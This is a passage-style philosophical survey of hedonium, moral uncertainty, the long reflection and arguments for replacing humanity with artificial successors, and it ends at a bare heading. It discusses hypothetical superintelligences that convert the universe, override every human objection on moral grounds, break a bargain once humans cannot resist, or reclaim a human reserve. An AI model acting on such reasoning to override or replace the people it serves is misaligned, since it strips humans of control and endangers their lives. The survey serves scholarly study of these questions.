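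On this view, the shortcuts Bostrom's pleasure-maximising AI would take, such as dropping memory, might remove the happiness. Armstrong suspects that the smallest truly happy system would have to be more complex than a human mind, because it would also need a rich enough environment.

His argument works well against a program that merely reports happiness but is less convincing about raw pleasure. A baby can enjoy warmth without any concept of enjoyment, and an animal with far fewer thoughts than a person may be just as happy. What makes a system conscious may also differ from what gives its symbols meaning. If pleasure depends on some particular process in the brain, a small circuit that reproduces that process might feel pleasure regardless of its labels. Nobody knows which process that is, so the circuit's minimum size is also unknown.

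Even if Armstrong is right, a happy mind would have to require far more energy before replacing humanity stopped increasing total well-being. In the earlier example, an optimised mind produced 1 unit of well-being per unit of energy, against 0.01 for a human. If the extra complexity meant the optimised mind needed fifty times as much energy, it would still produce 0.02, and replacement would still double the total. Armstrong said he would probably not object to a universe of complex, varied agents who were as happy as possible, though he thought "hedonium" was a poor name for it.

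### The puzzle without hedonism

Many people who dislike hedonium would find Armstrong's alternative much more attractive. *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don’t Control the Long-term Future* describes an attempt to feel that a universe full of happy simulations would be good. The lives that come to mind are basically human ones, in which people meet, learn skills, make art and pursue goals. The essay argues that there is little reason to think a universe of maximised pleasure would contain any of this. But someone who values art and friendship for their own sake would have good reason to include them, and none of these activities requires biological humans.

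Artificial minds could presumably make discoveries, love one another and live freely. They would need more computation than hedonium, but might still need much less energy than humans. Suppose a year of such a life takes 10 units of energy, against 100 for a human year, and is just as good by Yudkowsky's standards. Then 1,000 units could support 10 human years or 100 digital ones. The advantage over humans has fallen from a hundredfold to tenfold, but the total value is still highest when humans get no energy. Rejecting hedonism makes our replacements easier to admire, but it does not by itself give a total utilitarian a reason to keep humans.

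Variety could be a reason to keep some humans. If human culture is a distinctive good and the first few humans add more to the universe than the next billion artificial minds, the best future includes some humans, though not necessarily many. Alternatively, someone could hold that a human life has extra value just because it is human. In this example, that extra value would have to be at least nine times the value of everything the life contains, because one human year uses as much energy as ten digital years.

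## Moral uncertainty and keeping options open, 2009 to 2020

Someone can find hedonism convincing and still think it might be false. If it is false, replacing humanity with hedonium would be a mistake that nobody could correct. Several writers who take the total view seriously have therefore argued that humanity should survive at least until we know more about what is good.

Suppose a person is 60% confident in hedonism and 40% confident in a view on which a good future needs human lives, called "the human view" here. Each view's best outcome scores 100 by its own standard and 0 by the other's. The person can convert everything to hedonium now, or wait while people study the question. Waiting gives a 90% chance of finding out which view is true and reaching its best outcome. Otherwise the future is worth nothing. The delay costs 1% of the future's value. Then

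converting now: 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60

waiting: 0.9 × 0.99 × 100 = 89.1

Waiting is much better, and converting would be better only if the person were more than 89.1% confident in hedonism. The assumed 1% loss from waiting is also high, since Ord estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that a year's delay loses about one part in five billion of what humanity could reach.

These scores assume that the two best outcomes matter equally. A hedonist might object that a universe of bliss is a far greater good than anything the human view has to offer. If hedonism's best outcome is worth 1,000 on a common scale and the human view's is still worth 100, then

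converting now: 0.6 × 1,000 = 600

waiting: 0.9 × 0.99 × (0.6 × 1,000 + 0.4 × 100) ≈ 570

With these credences, converting becomes better than waiting once hedonism's stakes are about 5.4 times larger. If they are ten times larger, reflection would have to succeed about 95% of the time for waiting to be better. If they are a million times larger, reflection could fail in no more than about seven cases in ten million, even if the delay itself lost no value.

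Two assumptions in this calculation favour converting. One is that failed reflection leaves a worthless future. If it only leaves people as uncertain as before, they can still convert afterwards, and waiting is worth 0.99 × (0.9 × 640 + 0.1 × 600), or about 630. The other is that conversion is certain to work. If there were a 20% chance that machines built today would feel nothing, converting now would be worth only 480.

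### A parliament of moral theories

Stakes are hard to compare even between closely related theories. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty towards a solution*, gave the example of an action that adds 5 units to total happiness and lowers average happiness by 2. This could happen when someone creates a person who is happy but less happy than everyone else. Anyone unsure whether the total or the average matters needs an exchange rate to weigh the 5 against the 2. Theories of duty or virtue are even harder to include, because many of them do not tell people to maximise anything.

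Bostrom had been working with Ord on how to act under moral uncertainty, and their best general answer was a metaphorical parliament in which every moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote, and you do what the parliament decides. If you are 90% sure of egoism and 10% sure of total utilitarianism, the egoists will usually win, but they may give way on something the utilitarians care about strongly. You might then live selfishly but donate part of your income to research on existential risk.

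Under ordinary majority rule, 51 delegates could ignore the other 49. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that the vote is decided by a lottery in which an option with 40% of the votes has a 40% chance of winning. That gives the larger group a reason to negotiate. In fact the parliament always takes the option with the most votes, so an option with fewer votes can't win by chance.

The parliament handles the choice between converting and waiting surprisingly well. Hedonists have 60 of the 100 seats, and supporters of the human view have 40. If they can't agree, each side expects a chance of getting its way equal to its share of the seats. Each delegate is certain that their own theory is true, so each expects reflection to vindicate it 90% of the time and values waiting at 89.1. Everyone therefore votes to wait. Nobody has to compare stakes across theories, so the result would be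 the same even if hedonism's stakes were a million times larger.

The agreement fails if the hedonists have more than 89.1% of the seats, because they would then prefer the lottery. The minority could try to win their support by conceding another issue, but few issues are important compared with the use of all accessible matter. Delegates might also agree to divide the resources.

Bostrom did not think the model was exactly right, and he acknowledged that it left much undetermined. The result can depend on how the delegates bargain and which options they consider. Suppose three theories have equal numbers of delegates. The first theory's delegates rank three policies A, B, C, from best to worst, the second's rank them B, C, A, and the third's rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of the parliament prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so whichever policy wins, most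 delegates prefer another. In a later formal treatment, *Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord called the proposal optimistic because it assumes that dialogue between moral theories is possible.

### Preserving the ability to recognise value

Those who argue for waiting also need to explain what people should preserve in the meantime. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012, published in a journal in 2013), Bostrom began with an event that would reduce biodiversity and have no other important effect. If you are unsure whether biodiversity is valuable for its own sake but sure that losing it would do no good, you have a reason to prevent the event. He concluded that a future can count as an existential risk because it might be terrible, even if there would in fact be nothing wrong with it.

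This example does not settle the question of replacement, because the loss of biodiversity has no possible benefit, whereas hedonium would be enormously good if hedonism is true. Bostrom's next example, in which a completely reliable genie offers humanity any future it wishes for, is closer. He wrote that even if everyone agreed on the wish, we might choose a future that seemed best but was dismally flawed. Elsewhere in the paper, he described a flawed future that has vast numbers of very happy minds but lacks "some other crucial ingredient".

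Bostrom thought that we might be confused about value and might not yet be able to imagine the best outcomes. He therefore saw great option value in preserving and improving "our ability to recognize value and to steer the future accordingly". He wanted humanity to gain much more knowledge, better judgment, more technology and resources, and a greater ability to coordinate across the world, without corrupting its values along the way.

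The hedonium minds Bostrom later described in *Superintelligence* might have no memory, planning or language, so nobody would be left to notice if their makers had been wrong about value. A human civilisation that waited could still build hedonium if it discovered that hedonism was true. This difference is the main reason to wait, even for someone who thinks hedonism is probably true.

However, the argument does not imply that humans should always exist. In a footnote, Bostrom wrote that humanity should ideally acquire the means to end itself, in case long and careful deliberation showed that a quick end was better than carrying on, which he considered fairly unlikely. He also saw no reason to think that the boundaries of the human species match what is valuable. He thought that permanently ruling out all fundamental changes to human nature might be an existential catastrophe.

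### The long reflection

Ord turned this reasoning into a plan for humanity, which *What is existential security* quotes from his book. Humanity would first reach existential security, where the risk of catastrophe "is low and stays low". It would then begin a "Long Reflection" to work out which future is best, and only afterwards try to achieve it. *The Precipice*, a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that Ord does not require complete certainty or consensus. People could use the Long Reflection to decide how much of either would be enough.

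The economist Robin Hanson thinks the long reflection is a terrible plan. In *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021), he quotes suggested lengths from centuries to millions of years. Ord himself suggested "centuries (or more)".

Ord (2020), in *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom to Ensure*, imagined a constitution for humanity that would protect it from catastrophe and otherwise settle as little as possible in advance. In his book's endnotes, he considered requiring a large supermajority for deliberate extinction. This would make it hard for people to choose extinction by mistake, but would still allow it if they came to see that it was for the best. Under such a rule, a convinced total utilitarian could campaign for hedonium but could not impose it.

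Humanity may not be able to reach safety first and think about values later. *Long reflection*, an encyclopedia entry, reports an objection from Hanson and others that reaching security would already require some of the decisions meant for the reflection. For example, a superintelligence that kept the peace for ten thousand years would need a rule for whether deleting a digital mind counts as killing. Its makers would have to decide that before the reflection began, and the decision could be hard to reverse.

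Safety might also make people worse at thinking. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that the outside world supplies information and rewards those who use it rationally. It cites Japan, which shut out most of the world for two centuries and apparently made no great intellectual advance as a result. The post considers the reply that competition tests mastery of the physical world, not moral beliefs. This seems right about competition, since a state with abominable ethics can win wars. But whether a given machine feels pleasure is partly an empirical question, and a society that had stopped experimenting would be badly placed to answer it.

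### How the total view comes to dominate

Three years before *The Precipice*, Ord co-wrote *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (Greaves and Ord 2017), in which moral uncertainty seems to have almost the opposite effect. Greaves and Ord asked what happens if people treat uncertainty about population ethics like any other uncertainty. For each option, a person would multiply the value each theory assigns to it by their confidence in that theory, add the results, and then choose the option with the highest sum. Philosophers call this maximising expected choiceworthiness, or expected moral value when the theories concern only how good outcomes are. The earlier comparison of converting and waiting used this rule.

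Greaves and Ord preferred it to the simpler policy of following whichever theory seems most likely. Someone choosing among many theories might be only 10% confident in their favourite, and that theory might recommend an option they are 90% sure is much worse than another.

They first considered adding one happy person to an existing population. Suppose n people have an average well-being of 10, and the new person would be at level 5. On the total view this adds 5. On the average view it lowers the average by 5/(n + 1), which becomes tiny as n grows. Now suppose someone is only 1% confident in the total view and 99% confident in the average view, and considers one unit of average well-being as important as a million units of total well-being. The difference that the new person makes to expected value is

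0.01 × 5 − 0.99 × 1,000,000 × 5/(n + 1)

This sum is positive once the population exceeds about 99 million. Changing the credences or exchange rates only moves the threshold. With any credence in the total view above zero, a large enough population makes the sum give the same verdict as the total view. Greaves and Ord say that the total view then "overpowers" its rivals.

They assumed that the exchange rate does not depend on population size. If a unit of average well-being counts for more in a larger population, because it benefits more people, the shrinking fraction may no longer matter. With an exchange rate of n + 1, the sum is 0.05 − 4.95 at every population size, and the average view prevails.

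Their second case compares the present generation with the future. They supposed that humanity would last another million years on average, with seven billion people in each century. The present generation could lower the chance of extinction by one in 100,000 by giving up 0.1% of its well-being, the equivalent of 7 million lives. Multiplying the 70 trillion future lives by one in 100,000 gives an expected gain of 700 million lives. The sacrifice is therefore better by 693 million lives on the total view and worse by 7 million on a person-affecting view. The first number is 99 times the second, so a person should favour the sacrifice if their confidence in the total view is more than about 1% of their confidence in the person-affecting view.

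In the third case, people can settle 100,000 planets if they accept a 10% lower quality of life for a century. Each settlement lasts 200,000 years and has a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life. The ratio of the stakes is then 100 million to one. Even someone 99.99% confident in the person-affecting view would have to favour settlement.

The total view overpowers its rivals because the value it assigns to a larger population grows in proportion to that population, while the opposing values shrink or level off. Greaves and Ord qualify this for critical-level theories, which also have unlimited stakes and on which an extra life improves the world only if its well-being exceeds some fixed level. Someone with 40% confidence in the total view and 10% in a theory with a critical level of 5 should act as if they had 50% confidence in a theory with a critical level of 1. That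 would count against creating enormous numbers of barely happy minds, but a designer could meet the objection by making fewer, happier ones.

The same reasoning applies to replacing humanity, which Greaves and Ord did not discuss. On Bostrom's figures, the local supercluster could hold 10¹⁵ times as many simulated people as biological ones. If the human view and the total view agree about the value of one happy human life, a supercluster full of simulated people is 10¹⁵ times as good on the total view as one full of humans is on the human view. Someone with one-in-a-million confidence in the total view would then give the simulated future a billion times the expected value of the human one. Hedonium, which needs less computation per unit of pleasure, would increase the ratio further.

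With stakes this large, the human view has almost no influence on the choice between converting and waiting. The better option is the one with the higher expected yield of real hedonium. Waiting would still be better if it made a failed conversion even slightly less likely, but humans would then survive only as long as their research was useful.

### Ways to limit the dominance

For theories that have no common unit, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, propose rescaling each theory's scores so that their variance, a measure of how widely the scores spread, is the same for every theory. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, explains that they do this separately for each choice, using only the options available. When there are just two options, the stakes are then equal for every theory that ranks one above the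 other, so no theory can dominate the rest by having higher stakes.

In the earlier example, converting scores 100 on hedonism, waiting scores 89.1 and keeping humans forever scores 0. On the human view, the scores are 0, 89.1 and 100 in the same order. The two sets of scores have the same variance. Multiplying the hedonist's scores by ten would not change the result, because the method would divide them by ten again. Waiting has the highest overall score, at 89.1, compared with 60 for converting and 40 for keeping humans forever.

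But the method is meant for theories without a common unit, and hedonism and the human view might have one. If both imply that curing a living person's headache is equally good, that shared judgment is a natural way to set the scale, and the stakes become unequal again. Greaves and Ord also point out that scaling by the available options makes the comparison depend on what those options are. If the only options were to convert or to keep humans forever, the method would favour converting, because hedonism has 60% of the credence. Scaling the theories over a much wider range of options can sometimes still let one theory overpower another.

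Another response is to reject rules that let tiny probabilities of enormous value decide everything, which philosophers call fanatical. Greaves and Ord use Bostrom's example of a mugger with no weapon, who promises any amount of utility in exchange for your wallet. However little you believe him, he can name a prize so large that handing over the wallet maximises expected utility, which seems absurd. Yet it is sensible to insure a house against fire even when the probability of one is well under 1%, so Greaves and Ord conclude that any change to expected utility maximisation should affect only extreme cases.

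They think their cases about extinction and space settlement are more like insurance than Pascal's mugging. They argue that, given the state of the debate in population ethics, an honest inquirer should be at least about 1% confident in the total view or a critical-level theory. They add that the recommendations in these cases are not repugnant, since most people already think extinction would be very bad and see no great harm in settling space. Most people would find replacement horrifying, so the second point does not apply to it, but someone who is 60% confident in hedonism still cannot dismiss the case for replacement as Pascal's mugging. A limit on fanaticism can protect humanity from theories that hardly anyone believes, but people who worry about hedonium often think hedonism is quite likely.

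Other moral views can also outweigh the total view. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, notes that it is not the only view with unlimited stakes. Views that give suffering more weight than happiness also have them, and may imply that a huge future is terrible if enough of its inhabitants suffer. These views do not especially favour humans, who suffer a good deal, but they would make it even more important to be sure that hedonium was not in pain. A theory on which ending humanity is infinitely bad would determine the choice at any credence above zero, but so would a theory on which it is infinitely good, which is a reason not to let infinite stakes settle the matter.

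Averaging well-being protects humans less than it might seem. A universe containing only bliss has a higher average than one that also contains people. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) also shows that many theories that do not simply add up value, including the average view, agree with theories that do when our choices cannot affect a large enough population. Suppose n beings exist at an average level of well-being q and someone adds m more at level w. The average changes by m(w − q)/(n + m), or roughly m(w − q)/n if n is much larger than m. The change is then nearly proportional to m, so an average utilitarian who thinks the universe is full of distant life should want more hedonium for much the same reason as a total utilitarian.

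### Whether later decision-makers would choose well

The 90% in the original example combines the probabilities that well-meaning people stay in charge, find the right answer, and act on it. If each has a 90% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all three is 73%, and waiting is worth about 72. At 80% each, waiting is worth about 51, which is worse than converting even with equal stakes.

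Keeping options open is worth little if the people who later choose among them will not choose well. A government that cared only about its own power might never ask what was good, and a society that knew what was good might not want to make the sacrifices it required. *Long Reflection Reading List* includes a 2023 piece by Oswald-Drummond titled "The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed". If careful and unselfish people control the future, they will probably avoid the worst outcomes anyway. Keeping options open is of little use in the futures people most fear, because nobody careful is in control of them.

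This is why Bostrom wanted to prevent the corruption of our values, and why Ord's plan begins with security. Both describe what would have to go right without showing that it will. A better defence of waiting is that the objection also applies to anyone who would convert the universe today, who would have to trust their own motives with less knowledge than their successors could have. Anyone with a moral theory to impose could use the same excuse, which was Yudkowsky's point about the al-Qaeda programmers. But the objection shows that keeping humans alive is not enough, because most of the option value comes from the institutions and habits that make people willing to change course.

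A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds that extinction is not the only irreversible state. A surviving humanity could become trapped in a lasting dystopia, and on some moral views no number of wonderful lives makes up for certain kinds of misery. The reviewer thinks a full calculation may still favour survival, perhaps only narrowly. In the example, suppose half of the 10% chance of failure is a chance of a dystopia worth −100. Waiting is then worth 0.99 × (90 − 5), or about 84, which is still clearly better than converting. If the dystopia is worth −1,000, the value of waiting falls to about 40. Someone who thinks the worst futures are much worse than the best are good therefore has less reason to wait.

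### Whether humans have to do the reflecting

If the purpose of waiting is to discover what is good, other minds might be better at it than humans. *For A Deep Reflection*, a 2026 blog post, argues that humans are unlikely to be the best possible decision-makers and that the most important choices should wait for better ones. A more patient and less selfish machine might succeed 99% of the time where humans would succeed 90% of the time. Option value would then be a reason to let it take over. Bostrom's definition of humanity allows this, since it covers any intelligent life that originates on Earth. His argument is therefore compatible with a civilisation of wise machines with no humans in it, though it rules out an immediate switch to hedonium, which cannot reflect.

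The usual reply is that nobody knows how to tell a wise successor from one that merely sounds wise. Yudkowsky faced this problem in 1997, when he had no way to test a superintelligence's moral claims. While humans remain in charge, they can correct some mistakes about whom to trust. In interviews in 2018, MacAskill suggested having AI systems do moral philosophy and present their arguments, while people made the final judgments. Control might pass to the machines gradually, perhaps over a very long time. People would then gain much of the benefit of better thinking without making everything depend on one decision to hand over power.

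Humans may also provide evidence needed for the reflection. If friendship or grief has a value that only those who have felt it can appreciate, a successor that had never felt either might overlook that value. Detailed records or simulations might supply the same evidence, though, and a machine that reasoned well would know what evidence it lacked.

A successor could go further and store human genomes and culture, so that it could bring the species back if it found that human lives were needed. This would preserve the option of having humans even while none were alive. The people who died to make room would not come back, but a total utilitarian would regard this as a small loss compared with the value of the future. Someone who holds the human view might regard it as most of what was at stake, and would have reason to refuse the handover even to a successor that was certain to find the truth.

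## A small reserve for humanity, 1998 to 2014

A civilisation could store human genomes and bring people back later, but it could also leave some people alive. The universe is so large that a superintelligence could turn almost all of it into hedonium and still give people far more room than they have now. Yudkowsky, Pearce and Bostrom all described arrangements like this, for different reasons.

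### A quintillionth for the makers

In *Singularity Analysis* (1998), Yudkowsky listed ways humans and superintelligences might share a world, some borrowed from science fiction. One was the "Mortal/Singularity Compact", under which every superintelligence would give a quintillionth (10⁻¹⁸) of its capacity to the species that created it. Members of that species would live in a simulation. They could stay there until they were intelligent enough to join the superintelligences, or to end their own lives if life proved meaningless.

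Yudkowsky's reason comes from game theory. He supposed that about one species in a quintillion can check how earlier superintelligences treated their makers before it builds its own. If such a species goes ahead only when it sees that the makers survived, keeping the compact brings about one extra superintelligence for every quintillion species. If each of a quintillion superintelligences gives up a quintillionth of its capacity, the total is the capacity of one superintelligence. A quintillionth is therefore roughly the most each could give up without the group losing more capacity than it gains.

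Even a strict maximiser could accept this arrangement, because it creates at least as much happiness elsewhere as the reserve gives up. But any one superintelligence could break the compact and almost certainly get away with it, since few species can check. It would keep the compact only if it chose as though it were choosing for all the others too. Yudkowsky gave the whole idea a low probability. Humanity is also not among the species that can check, so a superintelligence built on Earth would not owe its existence to the compact.

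By Bostrom's figures, a quintillionth of the Virgo Supercluster would support 10²⁰ simulated people at once, more than 10 billion times the present population, but only 100,000 biological people.

### Pearce's island of minds

In *Social Media Unsorted Postings*, Pearce suggests starting the utilitronium shockwave outside the biosphere, or outside whatever region posthuman civilisation occupies by then. Hedonium would fill the reachable universe except for "a negligible island (or archipelago) of minds" living on gradients of intelligent bliss. He calls this compromise "theoretically inelegant but pragmatically effective".

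This arrangement might work because few people would object to it. Pearce says that if you asked someone today whether an anonymous rock on the far side of the moon could become utilitronium, they would probably shrug. Strict negative utilitarians would not object either, as long as nothing suffered. Preference utilitarians want to satisfy people's preferences, and most people have no particular preferences about distant galaxies. Classical utilitarians do care what happens to that matter, and nearly all of it would become utilitronium, as they want.

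The compromise offers less to someone who hopes free people will one day settle those galaxies. It is also inelegant, because classical utilitarianism gives no reason to spare the reserve.

### Telling an AI to do what is right

Bostrom presented his version in chapter 13 of *Superintelligence* (2014), where he asked what goal to give a superintelligence. One candidate was CEV, which follows humanity's extrapolated wishes. Another was "moral rightness", which has the AI work out for itself what is morally right and do it. If the AI concluded that there is no moral truth, it could fall back on CEV or shut itself down.

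This resembles Yudkowsky's plan of the 1990s, but Yudkowsky expected any superintelligence to pursue the moral truth, whereas Bostrom thought its makers would have to give it that goal. Häggström, in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, guesses that Bostrom is right but points out that nobody has proved it.

Bostrom saw several advantages in an AI that did what was morally right over one that followed CEV. The makers of a CEV system have to decide whose wishes to include, which is hard in cases such as embryos, the dead, animals and digital minds. They also have to decide how much agreement the AI needs before it acts. If it needs a lot, a selfish minority could stop it from protecting animals or digital minds. An AI that did what was right would protect them whenever morality required it, even if every human objected. Moral rightness is hard to define, but so are CEV's conditions, such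 as people being more the people they wished they were. Bostrom thought an AI good enough at language might learn what people mean by either.

The main disadvantage of instructing an AI to do what is morally right is that the right act might be terrible for us. Bostrom therefore considered a weaker instruction, "moral permissibility", under which the AI does whatever humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would prefer among the morally permissible acts. The AI shuts down if the instruction has no clear meaning, if there is no moral truth, or if its makers acted wrongly in building it.

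How much this protects people depends on which moral theory is true. Suppose the AI can convert everything to hedonium, convert everything except one galaxy, or leave the whole universe to humans, and that humanity, on reflection, would prefer to keep one galaxy. If morality only forbids certain wrongs, such as killing people against their will, the AI may do what humanity prefers. But if hedonistic utilitarianism is true, the AI may do only what produces the most pleasure. It then has to convert everything, and the weaker instruction protects people no more than the stronger one. An AI following CEV alone would leave humanity the galaxy under either theory.

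Bostrom's warning that we would probably all die applies to both moral instructions. He added that the sacrifice would be bigger than it sounds, because we would also lose the much longer and richer lives that a friendly superintelligence could give us. He considered telling the AI to do whatever we would have had most reason to ask of it. But some philosophers think people always have most reason to do what is morally best. If they are right, this instruction also leads to hedonium.

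### What the Milky Way would cost

Bostrom suggested letting the AI convert almost the entire accessible universe into hedonium, "everything except a small preserve, say the Milky Way" (quoted in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*). A hundred billion galaxies would still produce as much pleasure as possible. In the Milky Way, humans and animals could flourish for billions of years and perhaps develop into "beatific posthuman spirits".

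On Bostrom's count, the preserve costs one part in a hundred billion. Ord later estimated that humanity could affect only about 20 billion galaxies, because the expansion of space carries the others away too fast. The cost is then

1 / 20,000,000,000 = 0.000000005%

The Milky Way is bigger than most galaxies. If it has ten times the average amount of matter, the share given up rises to one part in 2 billion. Either figure is far below the 0.01% that Shulman and Bostrom later considered leaving to humans.

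Ord estimates that each year of delay loses about one part in 5 billion, so setting aside one average galaxy loses as much as starting three months late. A total utilitarian who would wait 10 million years to make the future one percentage point safer already accepts far larger losses.

Ord's 20 billion galaxies are those reachable at the speed of light. Something travelling at half that speed would get half as far and cover an eighth of the volume, so the preserve would take up one part in 2.5 billion of the reachable galaxies. At a tenth of the speed of light, it would take up one part in 20 million. Below about 0.2% of the speed of light, a spacecraft starting from Earth might never leave the Milky Way, and the preserve would then take up everything within reach.

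Armstrong and Sandberg argue in *Eternity in six hours* that a civilisation spanning many stars could fairly easily start settling the entire reachable universe. A hedonium project that started from Earth would first have to spread across stars in the Milky Way, so the preserve would probably have to exclude some of them.

### Whether a small fraction is a small loss

Häggström thinks the fraction is irrelevant. He imagines Bostrom writing the last piece of the AI's program and choosing between hedonium everywhere and hedonium everywhere except the Milky Way. The choice affects only the Milky Way, so in his view the other galaxies don't affect whether it is right. He supposes the galaxy could hold 10²⁴ thriving beings as a preserve, or 10⁴⁵ even happier ones as hedonium. Choosing the preserve might then be a wrong that "dwarfs all other immoral acts" in the Earth's history. Häggström compares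 citing the fraction to excusing a murder because more than 7 billion other people are still alive. He shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve, but doubts that someone who acts on it gives morality much weight.

On the total view, this objection is correct. Let X be the well-being in all the other galaxies, and suppose for simplicity that each being counts for one unit. The choice is then between X + 10⁴⁵ and X + 10²⁴, and the first is larger whatever the value of X.

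The small loss of value from reserving a galaxy for people also does not explain why they should have all of it. On Bostrom's figures, one star could support 10 billion humans, and a maximiser would want to convert the galaxy's other hundred billion or so stars into utilitronium.

A total utilitarian therefore needs some further reason to allow a reserve. The reason could be that keeping one is morally permissible, that it is part of a bargain, or that we doubt hedonism is true. Bostrom's example rules out permissibility and doubt, because he supposes that hedonistic utilitarianism is true and that the AI knows it. Keeping the reserve is then wrong, since the AI could produce more pleasure by converting it.

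Bostrom relies mainly on his own preference, saying that he would be inclined to choose the preserve. He accepts that anyone who chooses it is not willing to put morality first whatever the sacrifice. They can still give morality great weight, he argues, because they follow it in deciding what happens to nearly everything. This explains why someone might knowingly do slightly less than a moral theory demands, but it does not give a committed total utilitarian a reason to do so.

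He then offers a reason that such a person could accept, which is a kind of bargain. If people will never agree to the morally best plan because it demands too much of them, it may be morally better to promote a plan that is nearly as good and more likely to succeed. Let p be the probability of success for a plan to convert everything, and r the probability for a plan with a preserve. Even if the people in the preserve count for nothing, the second plan is better when

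r × (1 − 1/20,000,000,000) > p

If p is 10%, r has to be higher by only about five trillionths. Since people are likely to resist a plan that kills them, the benefit of the preserve would easily outweigh the resources it uses.

The fraction is the right measure here because the preserve affects the chance of getting all the other galaxies. In Häggström's example, the AI will convert those galaxies whatever Bostrom types, so the preserve does not improve that chance.

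A maximiser who accepts this bargain has a reason to break it as soon as nobody can resist. The AI's makers would therefore have to build the preserve into its goals from the start. Bostrom thought people could promote the compromise honestly by admitting that they considered another plan morally better. Anyone who heard this would have good reason to inspect the AI's goals themselves.

### A reserve as a hedge

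If the AI doesn't know that hedonism is true, its moral uncertainty can justify a reserve for humanity. Bostrom says in a footnote that what the AI would do under the permissibility instruction depends on how likely it thinks each ethical theory is to be true.

Suppose a universe of hedonium scores 100 under hedonism, and the preserve lowers that by 0.000000005. Under the human view from the earlier example, hedonium alone scores 0, and hedonium with a galaxy of people scores 50. The preserve then has the higher expected score if confidence in the human view is above about one in ten billion. If hedonism's stakes are a billion times larger, the threshold rises to about 9%, which many people would still meet. But if they are 10¹⁵ times larger, as one might infer from Bostrom's figures for simulated and biological people, only someone at least 99.999% confident in the human view would keep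 the preserve.

A total utilitarian could think hedonium probably feels nothing and still favor converting the Milky Way into it. In the earlier example, hedonium produced a hundred times as much well-being as humans from the same energy. Even if there were a 90% chance that it felt nothing, a galaxy of it would have ten times the expected well-being of a galaxy of people. A total utilitarian gives no extra weight to safety, so conversion would be the better gamble unless the chance that hedonium felt nothing was above 99%.

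The calculation changes if the people in the reserve could discover the mistake and correct it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the hedonium feels nothing, and a 1% chance that the people would then notice what the machines had missed and put it right everywhere. The expected gain is

0.01 × 0.01 × 20,000,000,000 = 2,000,000 galaxies

in return for setting aside one. The expansion of space would put many of the converted galaxies beyond their reach, but even if they could correct only one in a thousand, the gain would be 2,000 galaxies. On these terms, a maximiser would keep the reserve until it was sure that the hedonium worked, and would then want the Milky Way back.

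## Philosophers on replacing humanity, 2017 to 2024

Academic philosophers have considered both violent and voluntary replacement of humanity, and most objections to one do not apply to the other. A maximiser that wanted the Milky Way back would have to take it from the people living there. One might object only to the taking, and think that nothing would be lost if people gave up their place willingly.

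### Shiller's case for stepping aside

Derek Shiller argued in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) that humans should one day willingly make way for artificial successors. Unlike hedonium, these successors could fall in love, write novels about self-doubt and admire a theorem, but they would not have the ageing, cruelty and unfulfillable desires that afflict humans.

1. We will be able to create artificial creatures whose lives are much better than ours and who use resources more efficiently.
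2. Resources are finite, so whatever sustains humans cannot sustain these creatures.
3. We should make the lives of future generations much better whenever the sacrifice for us is fairly small, even if this changes who will exist.
4. Humanity could die out without much cost to the people alive at the time.
5. Therefore we should bring about our own extinction and leave the resources to the artificial creatures.

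Shiller defends the third premise by comparing it with a principle most people accept. It would be wrong to enrich ourselves by wrecking the climate, even though the victims might never have been born if we had lived differently. Shiller thinks the wrong must be that we chose a worse future over a better one, because we didn't make those particular people worse off than they would have been. If so, it is hard to explain why we must avoid lowering future well-being but need not raise it. He adds that if harms to future people counted and benefits did not, we might have to reject good long-term policies, because most of them do some harm.

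Another possible explanation of the climate case is that we owe our successors decent lives, and wrecking the climate is wrong because it leaves them with less than that. People who left behind a world of contented human beings would then have done all they owed, even if machines would have enjoyed the world more. Shiller does not consider this explanation, and someone who accepts it can reject his third premise without denying that we have duties to future generations.

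Rejecting the total view is not enough to avoid Shiller's conclusion. If the Earth could support either ten billion humans at welfare level 10 or ten billion artificial creatures at level 50, the second population would have the higher average as well as the higher total. Shiller deliberately leaves open why we have duties to the future, so his argument also applies to people who reject the total view because of the Repugnant Conclusion.

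He rules out using force on existing people and does not ask anyone to commit suicide. Instead, each generation could be much smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He calls replacement "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species", but he does not claim that people are obliged to go along with it, since a right to reproductive autonomy may leave them free to have human children.

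Shiller considers three objections. The first is that human imperfections make life deeper. He replies that designers could give artificial creatures whatever imperfections improve a life, and that humans are unlikely to have the ideal set by luck. The second is that we could improve ourselves instead. He expects this to be harder than creating artificial creatures, and adds that even perfected humans would need food and space. The third is that humans add to the world's diversity. He replies that artificial creatures could vary far more than people do, and that if the species is worth preserving for its own sake, a token number of humans in small communities would be enough. In a footnote, he finds it about as plausible that we should replace all animal life too, because wild animals suffer so much.

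He accepts that some readers will take the conclusion as proof that one of his assumptions is false. They might deny that artificial minds are possible or that we could ever recognise one. He considers this reasonable but risky, because science might prove them wrong and they would then have no moral objection left.

In 2024 Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça proposed AI successors as insurance, to replace humanity only if a catastrophe such as a pandemic or runaway climate change wiped it out. They were willing to consider successors without conscious experience. *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on the proposal, doubts that these would be worth much. It asks how many of us would want to live extra years as a kind of sleepwalker, even if we finished an ambitious novel that nobody would ever consciously read. Conscious successors would be more worth creating, but if they were also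 happier than humans, a total utilitarian would question waiting for a catastrophe before letting them replace us.

### The benevolent world-exploder

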